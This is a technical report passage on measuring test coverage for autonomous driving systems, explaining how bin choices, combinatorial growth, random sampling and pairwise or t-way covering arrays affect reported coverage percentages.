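Coverage can't reach 100% if some cells describe conditions that never occur. Suppose the team moves its car to Tromsø in northern Norway, where the sun never rises above about 44 degrees, but keeps the same list of bins. The 24 cells with the sun between 50 and 60 degrees can never contain a drive, so coverage can't exceed 120 ÷ 144, or 83%, unless the team removes those cells from the denominator.

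Schallau and Naujokat (2022), in *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing*, give an example where the coverage percentage depends almost entirely on which combinations are counted. They ran 100 five-minute simulations of city traffic with 200 automated vehicles and 30 pedestrians. They followed each vehicle in turn and divided its journey into segments by road, which gave 113,767 segments of at least five seconds. They sorted these segments into classes using six different lists of conditions. Each class is a permitted combination of conditions, much like a cell.

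| Conditions used to form the classes | Possible classes | Classes observed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road network and roadside structures | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Weather, traffic density and time of day | 42 | 41 | 97.6% |
| Pedestrian situations | 84 | 76 | 90.5% |
| Moving road users | 96 | 70 | 72.9% |
| Roads and moving road users together | 360 | 175 | 48.6% |
| All conditions together | 5,040 | 1,338 | 26.5% |

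The table doesn't isolate the effect of bin width, because the lists of conditions differ as well as the level of detail. In the last step, adding seven kinds of weather and two times of day multiplies the number of classes by 14, from 360 to 5,040. Coverage falls by almost half, even though the number of observed classes rises from 175 to 1,338.

Schallau and Naujokat attribute much of the low final figure, 26.5%, to combinations that can't occur. They don't separate these from possible combinations that the simulations never produced, so a reader can't tell from the percentage whether the team should run more simulations or shorten its list of combinations. The gap isn't due to a shortage of data, because there were more than 22 segments for every combination on the list, and independent, evenly spread segments would have filled practically all of them.

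The simulations also show a weakness in a common rule for when to stop testing. Peng and colleagues note that chip engineers often stop once coverage levels off or they run out of time. For Schallau and Naujokat's list of road conditions, coverage reached 100% after 12,233 segments, about a tenth of the data. A team using only that list would have stopped there, but would have continued if it had used the full list.

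### The same effect in other fields

Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. When they group points on a map into districts, the resulting totals, averages and rates depend on the districts' size and boundaries. Suppose a country has 12 hospitals. If it is divided into 10 regions, every region may have a hospital, but if it is divided into 400 municipalities, at most 3% of them can. Redrawing the boundaries can also change this percentage even if the number of districts stays the same, because two hospitals that were in neighbouring districts may end up in the same one. District size corresponds to bin width, and district boundaries to bin edges.

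Robotics researchers have proved a similar result for swarms of robots that should spread over an area in a prescribed pattern. A common error measure divides the area into regions, compares the share of robots in each region with the share that should be there, and adds up the absolute differences. The total always lies between 0 and 2. *Quantifying Robotic Swarm Coverage* (Anderson, Loeser and colleagues, 2019) shows that the size of the regions can bring the total to either extreme, wherever the robots are.

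With a single region, all the robots are in it, as they should be, so the error is 0. Suppose instead that the regions are so small that each holds at most one robot. Let *T* be the total share of robots that should be in the occupied regions. These regions hold all the robots, so they contribute 1 − *T* to the error. The empty regions should hold the remaining 1 − *T* but hold nothing, so they contribute the same amount. The total is 2 − 2*T*. As the regions shrink, *T* approaches 0 and the error approaches 2, the worst possible score, even for a perfectly placed swarm. Anderson and colleagues add that the measure doesn't change when robots move within a region, just as coverage doesn't change with whether several runs in a cell are far apart or almost identical.

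Bin width can change which of two methods appears better. Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, compared algorithms that search for new patterns in a continuous version of the Game of Life, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. They described each pattern by 13 numbers, divided each number's range into seven bins, and scored an algorithm by how many combinations of bins its patterns filled. Two of the seven bins were open-ended, to hold values outside the chosen limits.

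Repeating the count with other numbers of bins changed the gaps between the algorithms but generally not their order. Above ten bins per dimension, the order changed in some cases. By then each pattern had its own cell, so the score was becoming a count of the relevant patterns an algorithm had found, however similar they were.

Their results also show that a grid isn't necessarily too fine just because it has far more cells than tests. Seven bins in each of 13 dimensions make about 97 billion cells, and each experiment produced only 5,000 patterns, so coverage as a percentage would have been practically zero. The number of cells filled was still useful for comparing algorithms, because the patterns were far from evenly spread and similar ones shared cells. A very low coverage percentage can therefore help compare two sets of tests on the same grid, even if it means little by itself.

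### Recomputing at several resolutions

A team should calculate coverage several times from the same tests, using bins half as wide and twice as wide, shifted bin edges, and a higher required number of runs per cell, and publish all the results. To do this, it must have stored the measured values. If it recorded only "rain bin 2", it can merge bins later but can't split or shift them.

In the running example, doubling every bin width gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cells, and halving every bin width gives 8 × 12 × 12 = 1,152 cells. The figures for the random runs below are expected values.

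| Tests | Double width, 18 cells | Original width, 144 cells | Half width, 1,152 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six runs from the first example | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| 144 runs, one at the midpoint of each original cell | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |
| 500 random runs, at least one per cell | 100% | 96.9% | 35.2% |
| 500 random runs, at least two per cell | 100% | 86.2% | 7.1% |
| 500 random runs, at least five per cell | 100% | 26.9% | below 0.1% |

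The 144 midpoint runs look slightly better than the 500 random runs at the original width, but much worse at half width. This is because the midpoint runs tested only one point in each original cell, while the random runs left a few cells empty but often tested several points in the others. The middle column alone does not show this difference.

How much coverage falls depends on how the runs are spread within each cell. Halving all three bin widths splits each cell into eight. If every filled cell has runs in only one of its eight parts, coverage falls to an eighth, the largest possible fall. Between the last two columns, coverage falls this much for the six runs and the midpoint runs, but by a factor of less than three for the random runs. Coverage can't rise when each bin is split exactly in two, so a published curve that rises as bins are halved contains a mistake.

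Shifting the edges reveals a different weakness in the midpoint runs. Suppose the team moves every inner edge down by half a bin and lets the remainder at the top form an extra bin. Speed then has edges at 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90, 110 and 120 km/h. There are now 5 × 7 × 7 = 245 cells, and the midpoint runs fill 144 of them, or 59%. Some of this fall comes from the extra cells, but the empty cells also show that no run took place below 10 km/h, in rain below 2.5 mm/h or with the sun lower than 5 degrees. The original bins hid this gap, which matters because a very low sun is one of the conditions most likely to blind the camera.

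The team should publish the number of filled and required cells next to each percentage. For example, Stefani and colleagues list 100 bins for the two aircraft's relative altitude and a bin coverage of 89.65%. Coverage of 100 bins should be a whole-number percentage, so a reader can't work out from 89.65% how many bins the data filled.

The percentage always depends on both the tests and the grid. A single run gives 100% if each attribute has only one bin, while any finite number of runs gives a figure close to zero if the bins are narrow enough. A continuous condition such as sun elevation has no natural bin width, so none of the columns in the table is the correct one.

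If each bin were made just narrow enough that the car behaves the same throughout, the right width would differ from one hazard to another. Glare might affect the camera only within a few degrees of sun elevation, while a worn tyre might matter across the whole range of heavy rain. The right width could also change with every software update. Publishing the curve lets a reader who worries about a hazard of a particular size look up coverage at that scale.

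A curve doesn't give a regulator a pass mark, so someone still has to choose one resolution, and they should choose it before seeing the result. Stefani and colleagues follow this rule in their paper on single attributes. They analyse different bin counts to set the number of bins, and developers may not adjust it to reach 100% coverage.

Their case study shows how hard the rule is to keep. They used 100 bins for most attributes but only 20 for the other aircraft's speed, for which they reported 100% coverage. They explain that the speed range is narrow, so with 100 bins some would have been sparsely filled, making one of their statistical tests unreliable. That is a good reason as far as the test is concerned, but it means they chose the bin width behind the coverage figure partly by looking at how well the data would fill the bins. Also reporting the coverage for 100 bins would have let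 readers judge how much difference the choice made.

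## How the number of combinations grows with each attribute

The running example has three attributes, but a real ODD has many more. Each new attribute multiplies the number of cells by its number of bins. Suppose the team adds the horizontal angle between the car's heading and the sun, in eight bins. Each of the 144 cells splits into eight, which makes 1,152. Adding road gradient in five bins brings the count to 5,760, visibility in five bins to 28,800, and traffic density in four bins to 115,200. If a run takes ten minutes, filling every cell once takes 19,200 hours, or more than two years of testing day and night.

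With *k* attributes of *b* bins each, the number of cells is *b* multiplied by itself *k* times:

cells = *b*^*k*

With five bins per attribute, the count grows like this:

| Attributes | Cells | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 3,125 | 52 minutes |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 113 days |
| 12 | 244,140,625 | 7.7 years |
| 20 | about 9.5 × 10^13 | about 3 million years |

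If a faster simulator speeds up the team's tests a thousandfold, the team can add only about four attributes of five bins each before testing takes as long as it did before. Wider bins save more time but distinguish fewer conditions. With two bins per attribute, 20 attributes make about a million cells, which take 12 days to test, but a car at 5 km/h then shares a speed bin with a car at 55 km/h. With 40 attributes, even two bins each would take about 35,000 years.

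A short list of attributes can produce a large number of combinations. Stefani and colleagues counted 55,296,000 cells for aircraft collision avoidance from only five variables, with 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins. Birkemeyer and colleagues used 31 cruise-control parameters with three ranges each, which would make about 6 × 10^14 combinations if all were possible.

### Why better test selection doesn't help

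Cheng and colleagues prove that nobody can avoid this growth by choosing the data cleverly. Suppose there are *n* attributes, each with α + 1 bins, and every combination needs at least one data point. There are then (α + 1)^*n* cells. Each data point lies in exactly one cell, so *N* data points fill at most *N* cells, and

coverage ≤ *N* ÷ (α + 1)^*n*

Coverage can reach 100% only if the number of data points, *N*, is at least the number of combinations, (α + 1)^*n*, where *n* is the number of attributes and each attribute has α + 1 bins. Since every attribute has at least two bins, the required number of data points grows exponentially with the number of attributes. For example, 20 attributes with three bins each make 3,486,784,401 combinations.

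The proof assumes the best case, where no two data points fall in the same cell. A team can therefore get a smaller number only by changing what it counts, for instance by removing impossible combinations, counting only pairs of bins, or measuring coverage without bins.

If each run passes through every bin of one attribute, the team needs fewer runs than there are cells, as with the 24 accelerations that could fill all 144 cells. But this removes only one factor from the product. With 20 attributes of five bins each, the team would still need 5^19 runs, which would take about 600,000 years at one run per second.

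### Attributes that interact

Two attributes interact when the effect of one on the car depends on the value of the other. Suppose a car brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. The wet road adds about 7 metres to its braking distance at 60 km/h and about 28 metres at 120 km/h. A team that tested the wet road only at 60 km/h would badly underestimate the danger at 120 km/h. Other attributes may not interact. For example, a weak mobile-phone signal might delay a map update by the same amount whatever the sun's elevation.

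If few attributes interact, a long list of attributes may not require an enormous number of tests. For example, 12 attributes with five bins each make 244,140,625 cells. If the attributes fall into four groups of three, with no interaction between groups, each group has 5^3 = 125 combinations, for a total of 500 group cells. Every run fills one cell in each group, so 125 runs can fill all 500.

To plan these runs, the team should list the 125 combinations for each of the four groups, shuffle each list, and build the first run from the first entry on each list, the second run from the second entries, and so on. If the lists were all in the same order, the first attribute of every group would always take the same bin number, and the heaviest rain might occur only on the steepest roads. After shuffling, any given bin from one group has a better than 99% chance of meeting any given bin from another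 group at least once, so the team has some chance of noticing an interaction it had ruled out.

The 125 runs are enough only if "no interaction" means that whenever the car fails, the conditions in one group would have made it fail whatever the conditions in the other groups. A passing run then rules out all four of its group cells as causes of failure, but after a failing run the team still has to find out which group was responsible.

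Fixed losses of safety margin don't meet this requirement, even though a statistician would say they don't interact. Suppose the car normally stops 15 metres short of an obstacle. Conditions in one group always reduce that margin by 10 metres, and conditions in another always reduce it by 8. The car passes with either loss alone but hits the obstacle with both. If none of the 125 runs combines them, every run may pass.

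The team could instead record the margin in each run and add up the largest loss from each group. It would then have to estimate 497 unknown numbers, one baseline margin plus 124 differences for each of the four groups, which takes at least 497 runs. That is about four times as many as before, but still far fewer than 244 million.

### Evidence for a split, and how it fails

Engineers can use the system's design to justify splitting conditions into groups. If two groups affect separate sensors, software and actuators, one group can do little to change the effect of the other. This argument is much weaker for a learned system in which one network processes everything. The driving system in *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines images from the front cameras into a single overhead representation of the surroundings. One part uses this representation to score possible paths, and another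 uses it to penalise paths that would hit an object or leave the road. Glare, or anything else that corrupts the representation, could mislead both parts at once.

Direct tests can provide better evidence. The team chooses two bins from one group and two from another, tests all four combinations, and compares the effect of the first condition at each value of the second. In the braking example, the wet road adds 7 metres to the braking distance at one speed and 28 metres at the other, so the interaction is 21 metres. If such differences stay within the normal variation between repeated tests, they support the split for the values tested. But two groups of 125 combinations have 15,625 joint combinations, so the team can usually check only a sample.

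Records of how often conditions occur together can't replace these tests, because two attributes can be statistically independent and still interact. A road's gradient is unrelated to the height of the sun, but the effect of the sun's height on glare depends on the gradient, which tilts the camera and so changes the angle at which sunlight enters it.

A single missed interaction can make a split invalid. If an attribute in the first group interacts with one in the second, and the team merges the two groups to be safe, the minimum number of runs rises from 125 to 5^6 = 15,625, one for each combination in the merged group.

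In aircraft collision avoidance, a few interactions can prevent the attributes from being split into separate groups. Stefani and colleagues explain that whether a difference in altitude is dangerous depends on the time left until the aircraft are closest and on whether they are climbing or descending towards each other. Altitude, time and vertical rate therefore belong in one group, and its 100 × 60 × 32 bins make up all 192,000 cells in their reduced count. In the running example, the team can't safely split the three attributes for the car either, because rain and speed both affect braking distance, and glare that delays detection is more dangerous at high speed.

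### Filling cells at random

The discussion so far has assumed that the team chooses the conditions for every run. On public roads, the team has to take the conditions it meets, so it will fill some cells many times before it fills others once. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after shoppers who buy boxes of cereal until they have every coupon in a set.

Suppose there are *m* cells and each run is equally likely to land in any of them. When *j* cells are still empty, a run has a *j*/*m* chance of landing in one of them, so the next success takes *m*/*j* runs on average. Adding up these averages from the first cell to the last gives

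expected runs = *m* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*)

For the 144 cells of the running example, this comes to about 800 runs, and for 14,400 cells it comes to about 146,000. The last few cells take most of the runs. Filling the first 72 of the 144 takes about 99 runs, while filling the last ten takes more than 420, and the very last takes 144 on average. This is why 500 random runs were expected to cover 97% of the cells, but filling the rest takes about 300 more. Since 800 is only an average, a team that wants a 95% chance of filling every cell needs about 1,140 runs.

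Random selection therefore takes 5.6 times as many runs as deliberate selection with 144 cells and about ten times as many with 14,400. This factor grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of cells. With ten attributes of five bins each and one test per second, random selection takes about five years, compared with 113 days for deliberate selection.

Real conditions aren't equally likely, which greatly increases the number of runs needed to fill the grid. In the earlier example of ordinary driving, each of the 108 cells with heavier rain has a 1 in 1,080 chance of occurring in a given run. Filling the whole grid then takes about 5,700 runs on average, compared with 800 if all cells were equally likely.

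If *p*ᵢ is the chance that a run lands in cell *i*, the team has at least a 95% chance of filling every cell once *n* is large enough that

Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n* ≤ 0.05

The terms for common cells shrink quickly, so almost all of the sum soon comes from the rarest cells. A cell with probability *p* needs about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of at least one hit. A cell with probability one in a million therefore needs about 3 million runs, however quickly the other cells fill. At ten minutes per run, that is 500,000 hours of driving. The runs must also be independent, so a thousand clips from one foggy morning don't count as a thousand runs.

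### Rare combinations in driving data

A combination can be rare even if none of its conditions is. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that about 4% of a large collection of real driving data comes from rural roads, 9% from night-time and 5% from snow or ice. If these conditions occur independently, rural driving at night on snow or ice makes up 0.018% of the data, or 1 part in about 5,600. A team collecting independent clips at these rates would need nearly 17,000 for a 95% chance of at least one example. Urban driving by day on a dry road, by contrast, would make up about 31% of the data.

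The grid in this example has only 36 cells, from four road types, three times of day and three kinds of road surface. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because long winter nights would make the combination more common, but drivers may avoid rural roads when it snows, which would make it less common.

If a bin has no data, every cell that includes it is empty. *DriveDiTFit* (2024) compares the conditions in several public driving datasets. Four kinds of weather (clear or cloudy, rain, snow and fog) and three times of day (day, night, and dawn or dusk) make 12 cells. The paper's table lists no snow, fog, dawn or dusk for nuScenes, so that dataset can fill at most 4 of the 12. Waymo's dataset has all three times of day but no snow or fog, so it can fill at most 6. BDD100K has data in every bin, but only 0.1% of its scenes are foggy and 7.2% are at dawn or dusk. If the two are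 independent, about 1 scene in 14,000 is both foggy and at dawn or dusk.

The simulated city traffic described earlier shows the same pattern. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,104 hours of it, counting each simulated vehicle's journey separately. Of the 175 classes observed for roads and moving road users together, 15 contained 75% of the segments.

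On multi-lane roads, four features that can each be present or absent (oncoming traffic, a crossing pedestrian, a vehicle ahead, and overtaking) give 16 combinations. Five of these never occurred, and all five included overtaking. Vehicles overtook in only 0.25% of the 19,913 multi-lane segments, or about 50. Oncoming traffic was absent from fewer than 5% of the segments, so if the features were independent, about two of those 50 would have had none, which is too few to cover the four combinations that have overtaking without oncoming traffic. These rates describe the simulator's autopilot, though, and human drivers may overtake more often.

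### How much data a list of scenarios needs

Developers have no agreed rule for when to stop collecting data. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that practitioners from several companies said it remained unclear when they had achieved sufficient coverage.

Hauer and colleagues proposed using the coupon collector's problem for this decision. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied this method to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a neural network on 9,841 three-second scenarios and had it sort them into categories by the movements of up to nine vehicles. They used each category's share of the scenarios as its probability. Then they added one imaginary category for a kind of scenario not yet recorded, and simulated random draws until every category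 had appeared.

The table gives the number of scenarios they calculated for 95% confidence that no category is missing.

| Probability of the imaginary category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

In the bottom row, the number of categories hardly matters because the imaginary category is so rare that the number of draws needed depends almost entirely on it. All three figures are close to the 300,000 given by the 3/*p* rule. In the top row, moving from 64 to 128 categories raises the number of draws needed almost eightfold, because the finer division creates categories rarer than the imaginary one. A category with only one of the 9,841 scenarios would need about 29,500 draws by itself, close to the figure for 128 categories.

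This probably also explains a disagreement with Hauer and colleagues, who concluded from artificial data that the number of categories makes no difference. With an imaginary category that has a probability of 1 in 1,000, they needed about 3,000 scenarios for both 15 and 45 categories, which is again 3/*p*. Their known categories were apparently all common enough to fill before then.

The 9,841 scenarios are enough to meet only the least demanding requirement in the table. Roßberg and colleagues describe their figures as approximations because they had to limit each calculation to 100,000 simulations. They also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping were about equally common. The category probabilities therefore don't match those on a real motorway, and a team recording ordinary traffic could need far more data to capture rare kinds of lane change.

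The same recordings can give 100% coverage when coverage is counted differently. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, extracted about 237,000 scenarios from highD, which covers more than 40,000 km of driving. They sorted these into ten categories, such as a vehicle cutting in, and labelled them with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Every tag appeared in at least 10 scenarios of every category, so coverage was 100% even when 10 were required.

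That count has 10 × 18 = 180 entries, and each new tag adds only ten more. If the researchers had required every combination of present and absent tags, each category would have had 2^18 = 262,144 combinations, for a total of about 2.6 million, and each new tag would have doubled that total. Many of these combinations are impossible, since a scenario with a vehicle ahead always has the tag for a vehicle in front. If all of them were counted anyway, the 237,000 scenarios could have filled at most 9%.

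Some developers keep the grid small and use it only to find gaps. Lim and colleagues sorted about 2,000 driving clips by acceleration and braking (six classes), turning (five classes) and the presence of vehicles, pedestrians and other objects (eight combinations). That makes 240 cells, with an average of about eight clips each. They then added clips from another dataset to the cells that had few. Their coverage chart counts clips along one axis at a time, so it doesn't show how many of the 240 cells were empty.

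Lim and colleagues found that a grid this small hides important differences. A construction detour, a school bus unloading and a drive behind an ambulance could all fall in the same cell. To tell such scenes apart, they used a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, to fill in 27 fields for each of 5,258 clips. Three of the fields are a free-text summary, a difficulty rating and a confidence rating. If the other 24 had only two possible values each, they would make nearly 17 million combinations, or more than 3,000 for every clip. The team used the fields to search for clips similar to those in which their system had failed.

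## Covering pairs and triples instead of every combination

Splitting the attributes into separate groups saves tests only if the team knows which attributes interact. T-way coverage assumes instead that no failure depends on more than *t* attributes at once, so the team doesn't need to know which ones interact. For every set of *t* attributes, each combination of their bins must appear in at least one test.

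### Counting pairs and triples

T-way coverage is the share of these combinations that the tests contain:

t-way coverage = bin combinations of *t* attributes that appear in at least one test ÷ all bin combinations of *t* attributes

The count includes every choice of *t* attributes. It gives single-bin coverage when *t* = 1, pair coverage when *t* = 2, and full-combination coverage when *t* equals the number of attributes.

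*Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with four variables, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each of which is either 0 or 1. The four tests are 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. Two variables can be chosen in six ways, and each choice has four possible pairs of values, which makes 24 pairs. For *a* and *b*, the tests contain 00, 01 and 10 but not 11. Across all six choices, they contain 19 of the 24 pairs.

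| What the team counts | Possible | In the four tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Pairs | 24 | 19 | 79% |
| Triples | 32 | 15 | 47% |
| Full combinations | 16 | 4 | 25% |

Coverage falls as *t* rises because each test covers a smaller share of the possible *t*-way combinations. One test contains half of the single values, a quarter of the pairs, an eighth of the triples and a sixteenth of the full combinations.

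Kuhn and colleagues also look at each pair of variables separately. Only two of the six pairs of variables (33%), *b* with *d* and *c* with *d*, have all four value pairs covered. The one with the fewest covered, *b* with *c*, has two. A report on these tests could therefore give the two-way coverage as 79% or 33%, and both measures are in use. From here on, pair coverage means the share of value pairs covered, which is 79% in this example.

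### Thirty-six runs for the running example

The car's three attributes are rain, with 4 bins, and sun and speed, with 6 each. That makes 24 pairs of rain and sun bins, 24 of rain and speed, and 36 of sun and speed, or 84 in total. The team's first six runs covered 18 of these pairs, so their pair coverage is 21%, compared with 100% for single attributes and 4.2% for full combinations.

A covering array is a set of tests with 100% t-way coverage. NIST (2016) describes it as a matrix, which usually has one row per test and one column per attribute. With only three attributes, a square table is easier to read. Each entry below is one run, and the number is its rain bin, from 1 (0 to 5 mm/h) to 4 (15 to 20 mm/h).

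| Sun elevation | 0 to 20 km/h | 20 to 40 km/h | 40 to 60 km/h | 60 to 80 km/h | 80 to 100 km/h | 100 to 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 degrees | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 to 20 degrees | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 to 30 degrees | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 to 40 degrees | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 40 to 50 degrees | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 50 to 60 degrees | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

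Each row repeats the one above it, shifted one place to the left. As a result, every row and every column contains all four rain bins, so the 36 runs cover all 84 pairs. They fill 36 of the 144 cells, or 25%. Covering every pair takes at least 36 runs, because there are 36 pairs of sun and speed bins and each run covers only one of them. In general, a covering array needs at least as many tests as the product of the *t* largest bin counts.

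If the team chose 36 runs at random, it would cover about 72% of the pairs on average. It would need about 240 random runs for a 95% chance of covering every pair.

Pair coverage depends on the bins too. If the team halves every bin width, there are 336 pairs, and the 36 runs cover at most 108 of them, or 32%. A new covering array would need at least 144 runs.

Suppose the run with the sun below 10 degrees, a speed above 100 km/h and the heaviest rain fails, and the other 35 runs pass. To find the cause, Kuhn and colleagues rule out every combination that also occurs in a passing run. The car passed in the heaviest rain with the sun below 10 degrees at 60 to 80 km/h, and in the heaviest rain above 100 km/h with the sun at 40 to 50 degrees. The cause is therefore either the low sun together with the high speed, or all three conditions at once. The team can tell which by repeating the run in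 lighter rain. This reasoning assumes that the same conditions always produce the same result. If a camera misses an obstacle only occasionally, one pass doesn't rule out a combination, and the team has to compare how often the combination occurs in failing and passing runs.

The 36 runs can also miss a failure completely. Suppose glare blinds the camera when the sun is below 10 degrees, but only in rain below 5 mm/h, because the clouds that bring heavier rain hide the sun. Suppose also that the car then hits an obstacle only above 100 km/h, where its braking distance is longest. The team has tested each pair of these conditions. It drove towards a low sun in light rain, but below 20 km/h. It drove above 100 km/h in light rain, but with the sun above 10 degrees. It drove above 100 km/h towards a low sun, but in the heaviest rain. All 36 runs pass and pair coverage is 100%, yet the car would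 crash in the one cell that combines all three conditions.

Covering triples would catch this failure, but with only three attributes, every triple is a full cell, so the team would need all 144 runs again. T-way coverage saves more runs when there are many attributes.

### Why longer lists need few extra tests

Suppose there are *k* attributes with *b* bins each, and the team makes *N* tests with randomly chosen bins. A test contains a particular combination of *t* bins with probability 1/*b*^*t*, so all *N* tests miss it with probability (1 − 1/*b*^*t*)^*N*. If C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* attributes from *k*, there are C(*k*, *t*) × *b*^*t* combinations to cover. The expected number that the tests miss is therefore

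C(*k*, *t*) × *b*^*t* × (1 − 1/*b*^*t*)^*N*

Once this average falls below 1, at least one set of *N* tests must miss nothing, because a set can't miss a fraction of a combination. That happens when

*N* > ln(C(*k*, *t*) × *b*^*t*) ÷ −ln(1 − 1/*b*^*t*)

The number of attributes, *k*, appears only inside the first logarithm. C(*k*, *t*) is at most *k*^*t*, so that logarithm is at most *t* × ln(*kb*). If *t* and *b* stay fixed, the number of tests grows no faster than the logarithm of *k*. For pairs of attributes with five bins each, 173 tests are enough for 10 attributes, 208 for 20 and 242 for 40. Doubling the number of attributes adds about 35 tests but squares the number of full cells.

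The number of tests, *N*, must grow at least logarithmically with the number of attributes, *k*. Each attribute has a column of *N* entries listing its bin number in each test. If two attributes had identical columns, the tests would miss every pair in which their bin numbers differ. All *k* columns must therefore differ. Only *b*^*N* different columns exist, so *N* must be at least the logarithm of *k* to base *b*.

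*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, by Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, gives an example from Bosch in which roads and lanes have 15 attributes, whose values can be combined in about 1.8 × 10^12 ways. PICT, an open-source tool that builds covering arrays, covered all 6,604 pairs of values in 420 tests. The team then added road friction, with four possible values. This quadrupled the number of full combinations, but PICT still needed 420 tests, because the same tests could also vary friction.

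Adding a condition late can require more new tests if the earlier tests all held it constant. Under the assumption that all 420 original tests had normal friction, PICT had to add 63 tests to cover every pair. When the 420 tests were instead given random friction values, ten times over, nine of the resulting sets already covered every pair and the tenth needed one more test. A team that varies and records extra conditions from the start may therefore have little to repeat if it later adds one of them to the list.

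Raising *t* increases the number of tests far more than adding attributes does. The table is for 20 attributes with five bins each. The last column comes from the inequality above, and a good tool can usually generate a smaller set of tests.

| *t* | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests possible | Tests that are certainly enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 25 | 208 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 125 | 1,478 |
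| 4 | 3,028,125 | 625 | about 9,300 |
| 5 | 48,450,000 | 3,125 | about 55,000 |
| 6 | 605,625,000 | 15,625 | about 316,000 |

At one simulated test per second, 316,000 tests take less than four days, while testing every full cell would take about three million years. On a test track, at ten minutes per run, the same 316,000 tests would take six years.

### Requiring more than one data point

In a covering array, one test is enough for each combination. Cheng and colleagues propose a version called k-projection coverage, which lets a team require more. Their *k* is the number of attributes considered together, which this report calls *t*. "Projection" means ignoring all the other attributes.

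The team gives every bin a whole-number weight. To find how many data points a combination needs, it multiplies the weights of its bins. (Cheng and colleagues also allow adding them or taking the largest.) Extra data points beyond this quota don't count:

coverage = data points counted up to each quota ÷ sum of all quotas

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary t-way coverage. Cheng and colleagues give every bin a weight of 2 in their earlier example, where six data points occupy three of 27 cells. Each single bin then needs two points, so coverage is 15 of 18, or 83%. Each pair needs 2 × 2 = 4 points, so coverage falls to 18 of 108, or 17%.

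In the running example, the team might give a weight of 3 to the lowest sun bin and 2 to the highest speed bin, and leave the others at 1. It would then need six runs that combine a low sun with a high speed. The quotas for all pairs of sun and speed add up to 56, so the minimum rises from 36 runs to 56. With six runs in the dangerous pair, the team could include every rain bin and find the glare failure described earlier, but the weights don't guarantee this, because six runs in the same heavy rain would also fill the quota.

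For 20 attributes with three bins each, Cheng and colleagues count 1,710 pairs of bins, compared with 3,486,784,401 combinations of all 20 attributes' bins. They print 10,260 for triples, but their formula gives 30,780, which is the 1,140 ways to choose three attributes times the 27 bin combinations for each choice. They apparently multiplied 1,140 by 9, the number of bin combinations for a pair. The correction doesn't affect their argument, since 30,780 is still far smaller than 3.5 billion.

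Cheng and colleagues prove that the required number of data points grows only as a power of the number of attributes, even if each data point fills just one place in one quota. In practice, each point helps to fill many quotas at once. With 20 attributes, for example, it contains 190 pairs. Finding the smallest data set is harder. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for weighted triples, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A team therefore usually has to accept a small set that may not be the smallest.

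### How many factors cause a failure

Covering pairs or triples makes sense only if failures rarely depend on larger combinations. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page on testing self-driving cars and similar machines, describes this pattern as the interaction rule. Under this rule, one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. The page cites research showing that all or nearly all failures involve at most six factors, and it recommends testing all five-way to seven-way combinations for high assurance. If no failure involves more than *t* factors, NIST considers t-way testing "in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing". This equivalence also assumes that the system behaves the same way throughout each bin.

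Kuhn lists six studies as evidence for the rule, and the most complex failure in each involved between four and six factors. The software studied included medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a distributed database at NASA. Another study examined TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, but the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. Kuhn describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive".

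Wallace and Kuhn reviewed 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States and found 342 involving software-controlled devices. Only 109 of the records contained enough information to tell how many conditions caused the failure. In all but three of those, one or two conditions were enough, and the most complex needed four. This result calls for caution because failures that depend on many conditions are probably the hardest to reproduce and describe, so they may be more common among the other 233 recalls.

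The pattern also varies widely between programs. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, summarise the earlier results:

| Factors needed | Share of faults, depending on the software |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% to 82% |
| 2 | 6% to 47% |
| 3 | 2% to 19% |
| 4 | 1% to 7% |

According to the same summary, two-way testing could detect over 70% of faults and three-way testing about 90%. A team that tests only pairs should therefore expect to miss a substantial share of faults, even in ordinary software. NIST reports never having seen a failure that involved more than six factors, but six is not a proven limit.

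These studies examined conventional software, in which a programmer writes conditions such as "if the altitude is below this value and the landing gear is up". Few programmers write a condition with seven parts, which would explain why few faults take seven factors to trigger. A neural network has no such list of conditions, and many small effects can add up to push its output across a threshold.

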